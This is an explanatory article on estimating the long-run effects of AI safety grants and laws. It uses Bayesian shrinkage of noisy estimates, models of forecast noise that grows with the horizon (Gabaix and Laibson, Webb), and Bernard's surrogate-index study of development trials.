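# Estimating the long-run impact of AI safety interventions under growing uncertainty

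## What a long-run effect is and how an estimate is combined with a prior

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the work (training people, doing research, writing regulation) aims at benefits that would arrive decades from now or later. Estimating its long-run impact means quantifying how much better or worse the world goes because somebody did the work. A good part of the subject concerns what to do with an estimate that is probably wrong by a lot. Many of the methods come from statistics and from charity evaluation, where people faced the same problem when estimating the effects of deworming pills and bed nets.

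Suppose a foundation makes a grant that trains forty people as AI safety researchers, and a legislature passes a law requiring developers of advanced AI systems to submit to outside audits. What would it mean to say that either intervention did some amount of good in the long run?

### The difference between two worlds

The long-run effect of an intervention is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it, summed over time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns this into a picture. Plot the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, with time along the bottom. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the effect of an intervention is the area between the original curve and the altered one. If v₁(t) is the value at time t with the intervention and v₀(t) the value without it, then

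long-run effect = sum over all t of [v₁(t) − v₀(t)]

The sign of an intervention's total effect can change over time. Suppose that under the audit law, developers and regulators lose 2 units of value a year for ten years, and the law then yields 1 unit a year for the next hundred. An evaluator who counted only the first ten years would report −20, but the long-run effect is +80.

This picture assumes that value can be added up, at least roughly, and that each bit of it belongs to a date. Many moral theories fit these assumptions, the simplest being one that measures value as total happiness minus total suffering. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not fit, because no single year has its own share of that average. Ord also does not discount value merely for being late, so a benefit in the year 2500 counts as much as the same benefit today.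 Distant benefits can therefore count for less in an estimate only because they are uncertain.

An effect also depends on what would have happened without the intervention. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Some of the forty trainees might have entered the field anyway, or another foundation might have paid for their training. Without the audit law, there might have been no audits, voluntary audits, or a weaker law passed two years later. Each comparison gives a different effect, so an estimate is hard to use without a stated comparison.

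### Predicting an outcome and predicting a difference

A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060 is making a state forecast, a prediction of what will happen. In 2060 anyone can check whether the catastrophe happened, and a few hundred forecasts of this kind are enough to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A funder needs a counterfactual forecast, a prediction of the difference an intervention makes. For an audit law, this is the difference between two state forecasts, one for the world with the law and one for the world without it. Only one of those worlds will ever exist, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked. A forecaster could be right about the 5% and still not know whether the law raised or lowered it.

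Nobody can observe the same unit (a person, a classroom, a country) both with and without a treatment at the same time, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a nine- or ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then takes a test. Nobody can observe the score that child would have received after spending the same year on the old course.

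People infer causes anyway, and Holland describes two ways they do it. One is to assume that the unit stays the same. A person who flicks a light switch off and on feels sure what the switch does because they assume that the room hasn't otherwise changed and that the earlier flick had no lasting effect. The other way is to use many units. Some children take a new arithmetic course, others take the old one, and the researcher compares their average results. This gives the average effect across the children, not the effect on any one child. Both ways rest on assumptions that are usually untestable, though people rarely worry about them in cases like these.

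IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, ran a programme called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to develop and test ways of judging what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Since history cannot be rerun, IARPA evaluated the methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. This is probably as close as anyone can get to checking counterfactual forecasts against known answers, but it is unclear whether someone who reasons well about a simulation would also reason well about an audit law.

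### Why AI safety is a hard case

Neither of Holland's ways around the problem works for the outcome that matters most in AI safety. The unit is the whole world, and there is only one. Companies, AI systems and governments also change from year to year, and a law that has been in force for a while leaves habits and institutions behind even if the legislature repeals it.

Randomised trials can measure some of the intermediate effects. A foundation with too many applicants could choose its trainees by lottery and, five years later, count how many winners and how many losers work in AI safety. That would be good evidence about the effect on careers, but not about whether those careers prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would either happen to both groups or to neither.

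Much AI safety work aims to prevent a catastrophe on a scale that would occur once or never, so there is no rate of occurrence to measure. A malaria charity, by contrast, can compare death rates before and after it distributes bed nets.

And the benefit, if there is one, is that something fails to happen. Some invented numbers show how little one learns from that. An analyst is torn between two hypotheses: the audit law does nothing, and the risk of catastrophe over thirty years is 10%; or the law works, and the risk is 5%. Thirty quiet years go by. The chance of thirty quiet years was 90% on the first hypothesis and 95% on the second. If the analyst started at even odds, the confidence that the law works should now stand at about 51.4%. A law that halved the risk of catastrophe would have left almost no trace of having done so. (A catastrophe would be somewhat better evidence, in the other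 direction, and would come too late to be of much use.)

### Signal, noise, prior and posterior

So the estimates have to come from models, trials of intermediate steps, and people's judgment, and nobody can check them against the actual long-run effect. They still carry some information, and the question is how much.

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that studies how to compare charitable causes. Its paper *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* treats any such estimate as a signal, which is the true effect at some date plus a random error. This error is called noise, and its variance (the average squared error, for a signal that is right on average) measures how bad it is. A two-minute back-of-the-envelope calculation is very noisy, much more so than a well-run trial. Noise also tends to grow with the horizon, the time between making a prediction and the date of the outcome.

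The prior is the analyst's distribution of belief about the effect before seeing the signal. Its mean is the best guess, and its variance reflects how far the analyst thinks real effects fall from that guess. Rethink Priorities uses a prior mean of zero, which amounts to believing, before any research, that an intervention is as likely to hurt as to help and that zero is the most likely single value for its effect. The posterior is the distribution of belief after combining the prior with the signal.

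If the prior and the noise both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and the noise is independent of the true effect, the combination has an exact formula, which Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, gives as the standard case:

weight on the signal = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

posterior mean = weight × signal + (1 − weight) × prior mean

Signals for a thousand different interventions would vary partly because the interventions really differ and partly because of noise. These two sources are independent, so their variances add up to the formula's denominator. The weight on the signal is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. If half of the variance is noise, interventions whose signals are 100 units above the average are really, on average, 50 units above it. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this movement from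 the signal toward the prior mean.

Suppose the grant and the law have the same prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50 units, so the prior variance is 2,500. They also have the same signal, 100 units of value in a particular future year. The foundation has decent records from training programmes it has run before, so the noise on the grant's signal also has a variance of 2,500. The weight on the signal is 2,500 ÷ 5,000, or one half, and the posterior mean is 50. The law has no close precedent, and the noise on its signal has a variance of 22,500, nine times that of the prior. The weight on the signal is 2,500 ÷ 25,000, or one tenth, and the posterior mean is 10.

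Nine times the variance is only three times the standard deviation. A typical error of 150 units instead of 50, which does not sound unreasonable for a new kind of law, reduces the posterior mean from the same signal to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The law would need a signal of 500 for its posterior mean to equal the grant's.

The analyst knows hardly more about the law after the estimate than before it. The posterior variance for the law is 2,250, barely below the prior variance of 2,500, while for the grant it has halved to 1,250. The law's posterior mean of 10 therefore doesn't show that the law does little.

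The exact ratio depends on the assumption of bell curves, but the direction of the effect holds more generally. Vaeth proves that a less precise signal leaves the posterior mean closer to the prior mean, whatever the signal's value, if the prior is symmetric and log-concave (roughly, it has a single peak and tails that thin out at least exponentially fast) and the noise is symmetric and single-peaked. Outside such conditions the result can fail, and the posterior mean can even be further from the prior mean than the signal is. It is reasonable to doubt that beliefs about AI safety interventions are symmetric and log-concave.

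### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Among charity evaluators, the best-known source of this practice is *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. GiveWell researches charities and recommends some of them to donors. Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses together, reason that the product is as likely to be too low as too high, and then treat it as the expected value of a donation. One of his examples was close to AI safety. It was the claim that charities working against sudden human extinction must be the best ones, because the stakes are so large that any imaginable probability of success would be enough.

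People tend to miss the point in the title's parenthesis, which is that an estimate can be right on average and still be a bad thing to believe. Ord explained why in a comment under the post, using the example of someone who scores 150 on an unbiased IQ test. If the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, the best prediction for that person's next score is below 150, because scores of 150 are rare enough that good luck probably helped.

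Karnofsky illustrates this with a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone sees that the old one is the safer bet, but ranking by raw averages puts the new one first. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate averaged each beer's v reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site-wide mean, which was 3.66 at the time, so the beer's own average had a weight of v ÷ (v + 10). With this formula, three five-star reviews give a beer a score of about 3.97, and a hundred give it 4.88. The formula is equivalent to the rule for combining a normal prior with a normal estimate. Averaging v independent reviews divides the noise variance by v, and the ten imaginary reviews assume that the noise in one review has ten times the variance of true beer quality.

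Charities have no count of reviews, so GiveWell proposed the normal prior with normal "estimate error", and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims a value of X on grounds so rough that the error also has standard deviation X. The posterior mean is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.01 for X = 100. Above X = 1, larger claims therefore raise the posterior mean less. Karnofsky also used this result to argue against ad hoc caution. A donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the whole calculation is wrong still values the action at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X grows, so even this apparently extreme discount can be far too small.

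That result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that the prior is normal. Ord agreed that estimates should be adjusted toward a prior, and said that Giving What We Can, the donors' organisation he spoke for, had done this informally since before its launch in 2009. Karnofsky was unconvinced, because the organisation kept quoting unadjusted figures. But Ord denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for such extravagant claims, and with a different prior the discount can be much smaller. This disagreement about the prior is probably the one in the exchange that matters most for judging the stakes of AI.

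Karnofsky suggested that a noisy estimate should gain weight when other, largely independent estimates agree with it. Nine estimates of the audit law's effect, each as noisy as the first, with independent errors and an average of 100, would have a combined noise variance of 2,500 and raise the posterior mean from 10 to 50. But independent estimates are hard to get. Nine analysts who all borrow the same guess about the probability of catastrophe provide much less evidence than nine independent estimates would.

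He also doubted that anyone could do the adjustment formally. Setting a prior requires choosing a reference class, and for a deworming charity he could not say whether that should be other deworming charities, health charities, or charities in general. The choice is harder for the audit law, because there are few other AI laws, and safety laws for aviation or medicines may or may not resemble it.

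GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, describes a similar practice, in which staff adjust model inputs by judgment and do not specify a prior as a mathematical distribution. One trial of childhood deworming found incomes 10% higher in adulthood. GiveWell keeps only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it looks implausibly large given the small changes in outcomes such as years of schooling. With a prior mean of zero, a weight of 13% would mean that the noise has nearly seven times the variance of the prior. By contrast, GiveWell takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because it comes from several well-conducted trials that broadly agree. GiveWell believes that the deworming adjustment makes its model more accurate but concedes that it does not know. Even with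 a randomised trial and participants whose incomes researchers can measure, it never observes deworming's true effect on income.

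## How growing noise shrinks estimates of distant effects

One weight is enough when there is one number to adjust, such as deworming's effect on adult income. A long-run effect is a sum over many years, some much harder to predict than others. A signal for what the audit law will do in its fifth year is presumably less noisy than one for its five-hundredth. So each year needs its own weight, and how quickly the weights fall determines how much of the total can come from the distant future.

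### Gabaix and Laibson's model

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson worked out such weights while trying to explain impatience. People tend to act as if they prefer earlier rewards to later ones, and economists have usually treated this as a matter of taste. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson 2022, first circulated in 2017) shows that someone who cares equally about every date but predicts distant dates less accurately would act in much the same way.

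Their agent wants to know u, the true value of an event t years away. She can't observe it, so she imagines the event and arrives at a signal s = u + ε. The noise ε is normal, with mean zero and a variance f(t) that increases with t. Her prior for u is also normal, with a mean of zero for now.

With normal distributions, the posterior mean is a fixed fraction of the signal, D(t) × s. To find the fraction, consider the error that remains, u − D(t) × s. This error must be uncorrelated with the signal, because otherwise the agent could improve her guess by leaning on the signal a bit more or a bit less. Since everything here averages zero, that means the average of [u − D(t) × s] × s is zero, and so

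D(t) = average of (u × s) ÷ average of s²

The noise is independent of u, so the average of u × s is just the average of u², which is the prior variance. The average of s² is the prior variance plus f(t). Therefore

D(t) = prior variance ÷ [prior variance + f(t)] = 1 ÷ [1 + f(t) ÷ prior variance]

This is the same weight that reduced the audit law's signal from 100 to 10, except that it now depends on the date.

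The case that Gabaix and Laibson study most closely is linear noise, f(t) = αt. It would arise if every additional year brought a fresh, independent surprise of variance α, because the variances of independent errors add up. The weight is then

D(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + at), where a = α ÷ prior variance

This curve is a hyperbola, and the signal's weight falls to one half after 1/a years. Rethink Priorities estimated from trials of development programmes that a is about 1/60 per year. At that rate, the weight is 1/2 in year 60, 1/11 in year 600 and 1/101 in year 6,000.

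Ordinary discounting shrinks distant benefits much faster than this. A constant discount rate of 1/60 a year (about 1.7%) would give a benefit in year 600 a weight of roughly 1/20,000. Noise can produce a constant discount rate too, but only if its variance grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. If the variance grows linearly or more slowly, the implied discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens.

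The audit law costs 2 units a year for ten years and then yields 1 unit a year for a hundred, so at face value it is worth +80. With a = 1/60, the early costs keep about 92% of their face value and the later benefits only 53%, which reduces the total to about +35. If noise grew so fast that the weight halved in less than six years, the total would be negative, even with the same forecast for each year.

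### Why this is not a preference for the present

Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no time preference, but her noisy view of the future can make her act as if she did. One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole ten seconds ahead. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 units, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. Most potholes are small, so her prior for the loss from hitting one has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Her view from this distance has a noise variance of 9, so she gives her signal a weight of one tenth. On average, drivers in her position expect a loss of 1.3. Because this is less than the loss from swerving, she drives on and loses 4.

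Choices alone may not reveal whether someone discounts the future because their forecasts are noisy or because they care less about it. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a social scientist who fitted a standard discounting model to their agent's choices would recover D(t), suitably scaled, and could easily mistake it for the agent's taste. Better information raises D(t), and perfect information would bring it to 1 at every horizon, but a person who simply cares less about the future would still discount it. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys making an abstract choice on a computer acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second. The same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. It seems unlikely that their attitude to the future had changed between tasks.

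Research into long-run effects can therefore lead a funder to give those effects more weight. Two benefits in the same year can also need different weights if one comes from a well-understood training programme and the other from a new kind of law, whereas a discount rate applied by date would weight them equally.

Another difference is that shrinkage pulls an estimate toward the prior mean, which need not be zero. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a prior mean of 1 and a = 0.1. On average, an event with a true value of −1 looks worthless from ten years away and beneficial from further away. An event worth 1/2 looks better the more distant it is. An analyst who started out convinced that AI safety laws generally help could therefore receive a signal that a law will do harm in 2300 and still expect a benefit. If the prior mean is zero, distant harms and distant benefits shrink by the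 same fraction.

### Webb's comparison of two interventions

In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021), Duncan Webb applies the model to altruism. Webb asks whether the effects of an action become unpredictable so quickly that near-term effects should decide most choices, even for people who care about every century equally. Webb's altruist has a signal for the benefit of each intervention in every future year. She multiplies each signal by D(t) and adds up the results.

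In Webb's example, two programmes cost the same. The signal for a bed-net programme is 100 units a year for 70 years, after which the people it helped have died. The signal for a long-term programme, such as cutting carbon emissions, is zero until year 200 and then 50 units a year until year 1,000. At face value, the bed-net programme is worth 7,000 units and the long-term programme 40,000, or 5.7 times as much.

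To shrink these totals, the altruist needs the area under the hyperbola 1 ÷ (1 + at), which is a logarithm. Write s_N for the yearly signal of the near-term intervention and t_N for the year it ends. Write s_L for the yearly signal of the long-term one, which runs from year t₀ to year t_max. With ln as the natural logarithm, the posterior values are

near-term value = (s_N ÷ a) × ln(1 + a·t_N)

long-term value = (s_L ÷ a) × ln[(1 + a·t_max) ÷ (1 + a·t₀)]

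and the ratio of long-term to near-term value is

(s_L ÷ s_N) × ln[(1 + a·t_max) ÷ (1 + a·t₀)] ÷ ln(1 + a·t_N)

With a = 1/60, the bed nets are worth 6,000 × ln(2.17), or about 4,600, and the emissions cut is worth 3,000 × ln(4.08), or about 4,200. The emissions cut has lost nearly nine tenths of its face value, compared with a third for the bed nets, so the ratio of its value to theirs has fallen from 5.7 to 0.9.

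| a (per year) | Years until the weight is one half | Bed nets | Emissions cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | never | 7,000 | 40,000 | 5.7 |
| 1/600 | 600 | 6,600 | 20,800 | 3.1 |
| 1/200 | 200 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 1.8 |
| 1/60 | 60 | 4,600 | 4,200 | 0.9 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.5 |

The ranking of the two programmes at 1/60 is fragile. They are level at about 1/71, so an altruist who thought the weight takes eighty years to halve, instead of sixty, would choose the emissions cut. So would one who expected the cut's benefits to last until year 1,200. The more robust result is that a sixfold advantage at face value can disappear even when noise grows fairly slowly.

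The start date also matters more than the end date. If the emissions cut began to produce benefits in year 100 instead of year 200, its posterior value would rise by about 1,460 units. The century from year 900 to year 1,000 adds about 300, although both centuries have a signal of 5,000.

All of this assumes that there is no noise at a horizon of zero, so the altruist knows exactly what the bed nets are doing today. That is hard to believe for a new kind of law, or for most AI safety research. Gabaix and Laibson mention a version in which some noise is present from the start, f(t) = κ + αt, which makes the weight 1 ÷ (1 + θ + at) with θ = κ ÷ prior variance. Suppose the initial noise has nine times the variance of the prior, as it did for the audit law, and a is still 1/60. The bed nets are then worth only about 660 units and the emissions cut about 2,080, which brings the ratio back up to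 3.1. Initial uncertainty shrinks the estimates for both programmes, and it makes the further shrinkage over time proportionally smaller. A funder who is deeply unsure about both present and future effects therefore has less reason to favour the near term than one who is unsure only about future effects.

Webb's result rests on further assumptions:

- The prior and the noise are normal, which gives D(t) its exact form. Under Vaeth's conditions other shapes also give more shrinkage at longer horizons, though not necessarily along a hyperbola.
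- The prior mean is zero in every year, and the signals are right on average at every horizon.
- The prior variance is the same for every year, so before seeing any signal the altruist thinks a large effect in year 1,000 exactly as likely as a large effect next year.
- She updates each year separately. A signal about year 50 tells her nothing about year 51.

Webb also thinks the model a poor fit for interventions that push the world into a persistent state, such as extinction or lasting safety.

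### Streams that last a billion years

In the linear model, extending the future by several billion years adds surprisingly little to the estimate, even though a common argument for working on extinction risk is that the future could be extremely long. Rethink Priorities notes that some of the signals in its cost-effectiveness model depend on projections that far ahead.

A signal of 1 unit a year for a billion years has a face value of a billion units. With a = 1/60, its posterior value is 60 × ln(1 + 1,000,000,000 ÷ 60), or about 1,000 units. The first thousand years contribute 172 of these units, and the first million years contribute 583. After the first few centuries, each tenfold increase in length adds about 138 units. The second half of the billion years adds 42 units, the same as the first sixty years.

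The total does keep growing, so an endless stream has infinite value in this model. Webb generalizes the error function to f(t) = αt^β, where β sets the shape of the growth. Noise grows at a steady rate if β is 1, at an increasing rate if β is above 1, and at a decreasing rate if β is below 1. At long horizons the noise swamps the prior variance, and the posterior mean for year t is close to s ÷ (a·t^β). Adding up 1/t^β over endless years gives a finite sum only if β is greater than 1. Hence Webb's threshold: an endless constant stream has infinite posterior value if β is at most 1, and finite value if β exceeds 1. For a stream that starts in year t₀, Webb shows that the finite value is at most

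s ÷ [a × (β − 1) × t₀^(β − 1)]

In Webb's account, the stakes grow with the length of the stream, but predictability falls. When β is above 1, the loss of predictability outweighs the growth in stakes.

At β = 1, the stream of 1 unit a year takes more than 10³⁵ years to overtake Webb's bed nets, so the threshold does not mark the point at which the long term starts to dominate in practice. The total over a plausible length of time is what matters for a decision, and it depends on β both above and below the threshold.

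To compare different shapes fairly, set each curve so that the weight is one half in year 60. A billion-year stream of 1 unit a year is then worth about 46,000 units if β is 2/3, about 1,000 if β is 1, and about 145 if β is 3/2. Yet in year 20 the three weights are 0.68, 0.75 and 0.84. Somebody who had twenty years of forecasts to learn from would need to distinguish between these fairly similar numbers in order to settle a difference of more than 300-fold in the total. (The curve with the highest weight in year 20 also has the lowest total, so even the direction of an early difference can mislead.)

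The noise might also stop growing. If it levels off at nine times the prior variance, the weight never falls below one tenth, and the billion-year stream is worth at least 100 million units. Gabaix and Laibson's derivation of D(t) allows this case because it holds for any f(t).

### Signals that grow with time

These constant streams may understate long-run benefits. If the population grows, a law that makes each person slightly safer does more good each century than in the one before. Webb treats the constant signal as a simplification and accepts that a growing signal could favour the long-term intervention.

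Suppose the signal for the emissions cut still starts at 50 units in year 200 but then rises in proportion to the date, reaching 250 in year 1,000. With the same noise as before and a = 1/60, the cut's posterior value rises from about 4,200 units to about 10,700, more than twice the value of the bed nets.

Growth in the signal also raises the threshold for a finite total. If the signal grows as t^γ and the noise variance as t^β, the posterior mean for a distant year is roughly proportional to t^(γ − β), so the total over all future years is finite only if β exceeds 1 + γ. For a signal that grows linearly, β must exceed 2. If the noise variance also grows linearly, the posterior mean settles at a constant amount per year, and a stream that lasts twice as long is worth about twice as much. If the signal grows exponentially, no value of β keeps the total finite.

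But this assumes that the noise depends only on the date, not on the size of the signal. An analyst who predicts a benefit of a trillion units in some distant year is unlikely to be off by only a few thousand. It might be more natural to assume that the typical error grows in proportion to the signal. The noise variance then grows with the square of the signal, so β = 2γ. The posterior mean for a distant year is then proportional to t^(−γ), so it falls as the signal rises, and it falls faster when the signal rises faster. This applies the calculation Amodei wrote up for GiveWell to a claim that grows over time.

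Oddly, an endless stream whose signal grows with the square of time would have a finite posterior value, while an endless constant stream with constant noise would have an infinite one. This happens because the altruist's prior variance is constant. She assumes in advance that effects of a trillion units are as implausible in a vast future civilisation as they are today, so she attributes nearly all of any such signal to error. If her prior variance grew as fast as the noise, D(t) would not fall.

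## Measuring how fast predictions of effects grow noisier

The rate of 1/60 a year in the examples above is the yearly growth in noise divided by the prior variance. *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, which the economist David Bernard wrote for Rethink Priorities, estimates these at 0.0009 and 0.054. To estimate the growth in noise, Bernard needed many predictions of effects, made at different horizons, and measurements of how those effects turned out. Such records are rare because most forecasters predict events, not effects. Bernard took the measurements from randomised trials that had followed people for years, and made the predictions himself using a statistical method called the surrogate index.

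### Predicting late effects from early ones

Medical researchers can't always wait until patients die to find out whether an operation prolongs life. They can instead measure how the operation changes tumour size, use data from other patients to estimate how tumour size relates to survival, and combine the two. This works if the operation affects survival only through the tumour. Social programmes usually work through several channels, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2016) extended the method to many early outcomes at once.

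Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate it with a cash grant to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the grant will help the children finish high school, but the children are only ten. They need two datasets. The trial shows who received the grant, whether each child is in school at ten, and how each child does on a test. A survey of other people, now grown up, has the same information about them at ten and also shows whether they finished high school. It doesn't need to cover anyone who received a grant. The researchers then take three steps:

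1. In the survey, they fit a model that predicts graduation from school enrolment and test scores at ten.
2. They apply the model to every child in the trial. This gives each child a predicted chance of graduating, which is the surrogate index.
3. They take the average predicted chance among children whose parents received the grant and subtract the average among the others. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

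Suppose that, in a linear model fitted to the survey, being in school at age ten goes with a 30-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra standard deviation on the test goes with another 10 points. If the grant raised enrolment by 5 percentage points and test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, its predicted effect on graduation is 0.05 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 percentage points.

Randomisation makes the comparison within the trial fair, but the prediction needs two further assumptions. One is surrogacy, which means that among children with the same early outcomes and the same background, knowing who received the grant would not help predict who graduates. The whole effect must therefore pass through the early outcomes on record. If the grant also makes children more confident, and confidence adds 2 points to graduation without changing enrolment or scores at ten, the researchers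 will miss those 2 points.

Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded, such as family wealth, raises both enrolment at ten and graduation at eighteen. In the survey, enrolment then appears to raise graduation more than it does, so the predicted effect is too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a change to an online service raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention, so a prediction based on engagement would have the wrong sign.

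The other assumption, comparability, is that the same early outcomes go with the same chance of graduating in both datasets. A survey of people who grew up when high schools were scarce would give the wrong relationship for children growing up now.

Nobody can test surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because neither records both the grant and graduation for the same child. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a California job-training programme whose long-run effects were already known from a trial that followed participants at four sites for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at the other three. Using six quarters of early data, they came close to the actual long-run effect at Riverside, and for employment the standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-run data. The prediction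 can be more precise than the measurement because it leaves out variation in late employment that is unrelated to the early outcomes. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of such tests, so that future evaluators can look up which early outcomes are enough for a given kind of programme.

### Checking predictions against eight trials

For the Rethink Priorities study, Bernard used eight trials from development economics, including cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, conditional cash transfers in Colombia and Mexico, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the deworming of children in Kenya. The last follow-ups came between 5 and 20 years after treatment. He divided each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome in the control group to put different units, such as dollars of income and kilograms of weight, on one scale. He also flipped signs so that a positive effect is always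 good.

In every trial, researchers had surveyed the participants several times, so Bernard could predict the results of a late survey using only earlier ones, then compare the prediction with the measured effect. He could do this at several horizons for the same outcome. Predicting a ten-year effect from two years of data gives a horizon of eight years, and predicting it from six years of data gives a horizon of four.

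The data came from Bernard's work with Jojo Lee and Victor Wang, which tested the method on these eight trials and a ninth. Their main design uses the trial's own control group in place of the survey. Both datasets cover people from the same villages and years, so comparability should hold more or less automatically. Someone using the method with a survey from somewhere else would probably do worse.

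The usual measure of accuracy, mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between prediction and result. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how much the errors scatter around that average. If three predictions have errors of −0.15, −0.05 and +0.05, their mean squared error is about 0.0092. The bias is −0.05, and its square contributes 0.0025. The variance contributes the other 0.0067. Adding 0.05 to every prediction would remove the bias without changing the variance.

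The formula for D(t) assumes that signals are right on average, so only the scatter of the errors counts as noise. Bernard's predictions were too low by an average of 0.047 standard deviations (with a standard error of 0.027), so he added 0.047 to all of them. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018. Before the correction, the bias had added only 0.002 to the mean squared error, about a tenth of the total.

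The surrogate index underestimated the average effect across the nine trials by nearly half, with a bias of 0.047 against a measured effect of 0.105. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surveys left out some of the ways the programmes worked, and that most of these had effects in the same direction as the recorded ones. Their prediction models also pulled everyone's predicted outcome toward the average, which narrowed the predicted gap between treated and untreated people.

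Bernard could correct the bias because he had the true results. An evaluator who predicts the audit law's effects in 2060 can't know whether her predictions are too high or too low, so she will have to guess at a correction or leave the bias in.

### Separating distance from difficulty

Plotting squared errors against horizons can mislead about how quickly noise grows, because some questions are harder than others at any horizon. For example, deworming's effect on income may be harder to predict than its effect on height. If the dataset had mostly income questions at short horizons and mostly height questions at long ones, errors would seem to shrink as the horizon grew, even if each question became harder to predict at longer horizons.

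Bernard's remedy is to compare predictions of the same outcome. Suppose predictions of a ten-year effect on income have a squared error of 0.030 when made four years ahead and 0.034 when made eight years ahead. The difficulty of predicting income is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the increase of 0.001 a year. A regression can make this comparison by giving each question its own starting level (a "question fixed effect") and estimating one slope for all questions. This requires several predictions of each outcome, made at different times, which most forecasting datasets lack.

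Rethink Priorities estimates that squared error grows by 0.0009 a year with question fixed effects (standard error 0.0011, 95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031) and by 0.0026 a year without them (interval −0.0006 to 0.0058). Both intervals include zero, so the trials are compatible with noise that doesn't grow over the horizons they cover.

Bernard calls 0.0009 a year a very small increase, but it is an increase in the squared error. The typical error is the square root of that, and it reaches 0.105 standard deviations after about twelve years, as large as the average effect in the nine trials. The weight on the signal is still above 80% at that point because true effects varied a lot from one programme and outcome to the next, so even a noisy prediction helps to tell them apart. The prior variance of 0.054 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23.

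There is also a case for the larger slope, 0.0026. A funder today compares effects at different dates. Income in year 20 may be harder to predict than income in year 5, even when both are forecast equally far in advance. A comparison within questions removes that difference, along with all other differences in difficulty between questions. The larger slope includes it, but also includes differences in difficulty unrelated to time. Bernard prefers 0.0009, which is reasonable for isolating the effect of the horizon, but a funder choosing between near and distant benefits might want a slope in between.

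### From twenty years to six thousand

The weight on the signal falls to 10% when the noise has nine times the variance of the prior. The prior's variance is 0.054, so the noise variance must reach 0.486, which takes 540 years at 0.0009 a year. The weight falls to 1% when the noise has 99 times the variance of the prior, which takes 5,940 years. With unrounded inputs, Bernard gets 561 and 6,168 years.

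The same study's introduction on the Rethink Priorities website gives 1,600 years for 10% and 18,000 years for 1%, but the summary just above it gives 561 and 6,168. The larger numbers would require noise to grow by about 0.0003 a year, a third of the published estimate, and don't follow from the table of results. They may be left over from an earlier draft.

Bernard repeats the calculation with the upper ends of both confidence intervals, and with noise that grows at an increasing or a decreasing rate (as t^(3/2) or t^(2/3)):

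| Growth of noise | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until the weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 a year, fixed effects | 561 | 6,168 |
| 0.0031 a year, upper end with fixed effects | 158 | 1,735 |
| 0.0026 a year, no fixed effects | 187 | 2,047 |
| 0.0058 a year, upper end without fixed effects | 84 | 923 |
| Increasing rate | 68 | 337 |
| Decreasing rate | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The time for the weight to fall to 10% ranges from 68 to 13,276 years, a factor of almost 200. He leaves out the lower ends of the intervals because squared errors can't be negative and it would be odd if distant effects were easier to predict than near ones. That is a sensible reason to reject a negative slope, but not a slope of zero, under which the weight would never fall to 10%.

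Part of the spread arises because Bernard gave all the curves the same noise in year 1 and then changed the exponent. By year 20, a horizon that the trials just about reach, the increasing curve has a noise variance of 0.078 and the decreasing one 0.006, a twelvefold difference. If the curves agreed in year 20 instead, the weight would still take 16 times as long to fall to 10% with the decreasing rate (about 3,000 years) as with the increasing one (about 185 years).

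The extrapolation is extreme by the standards of professional long-range forecasters. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops special methods for horizons that are long compared with the available data. One of its examples uses data from 1947 to 2014 to predict the average of the next 32 years, a horizon about half as long as the record. Bernard's 561 years is 28 times his longest follow-up, and his 6,168 years is more than 300 times as long. He calls it a heroic assumption that the linear growth continues indefinitely.

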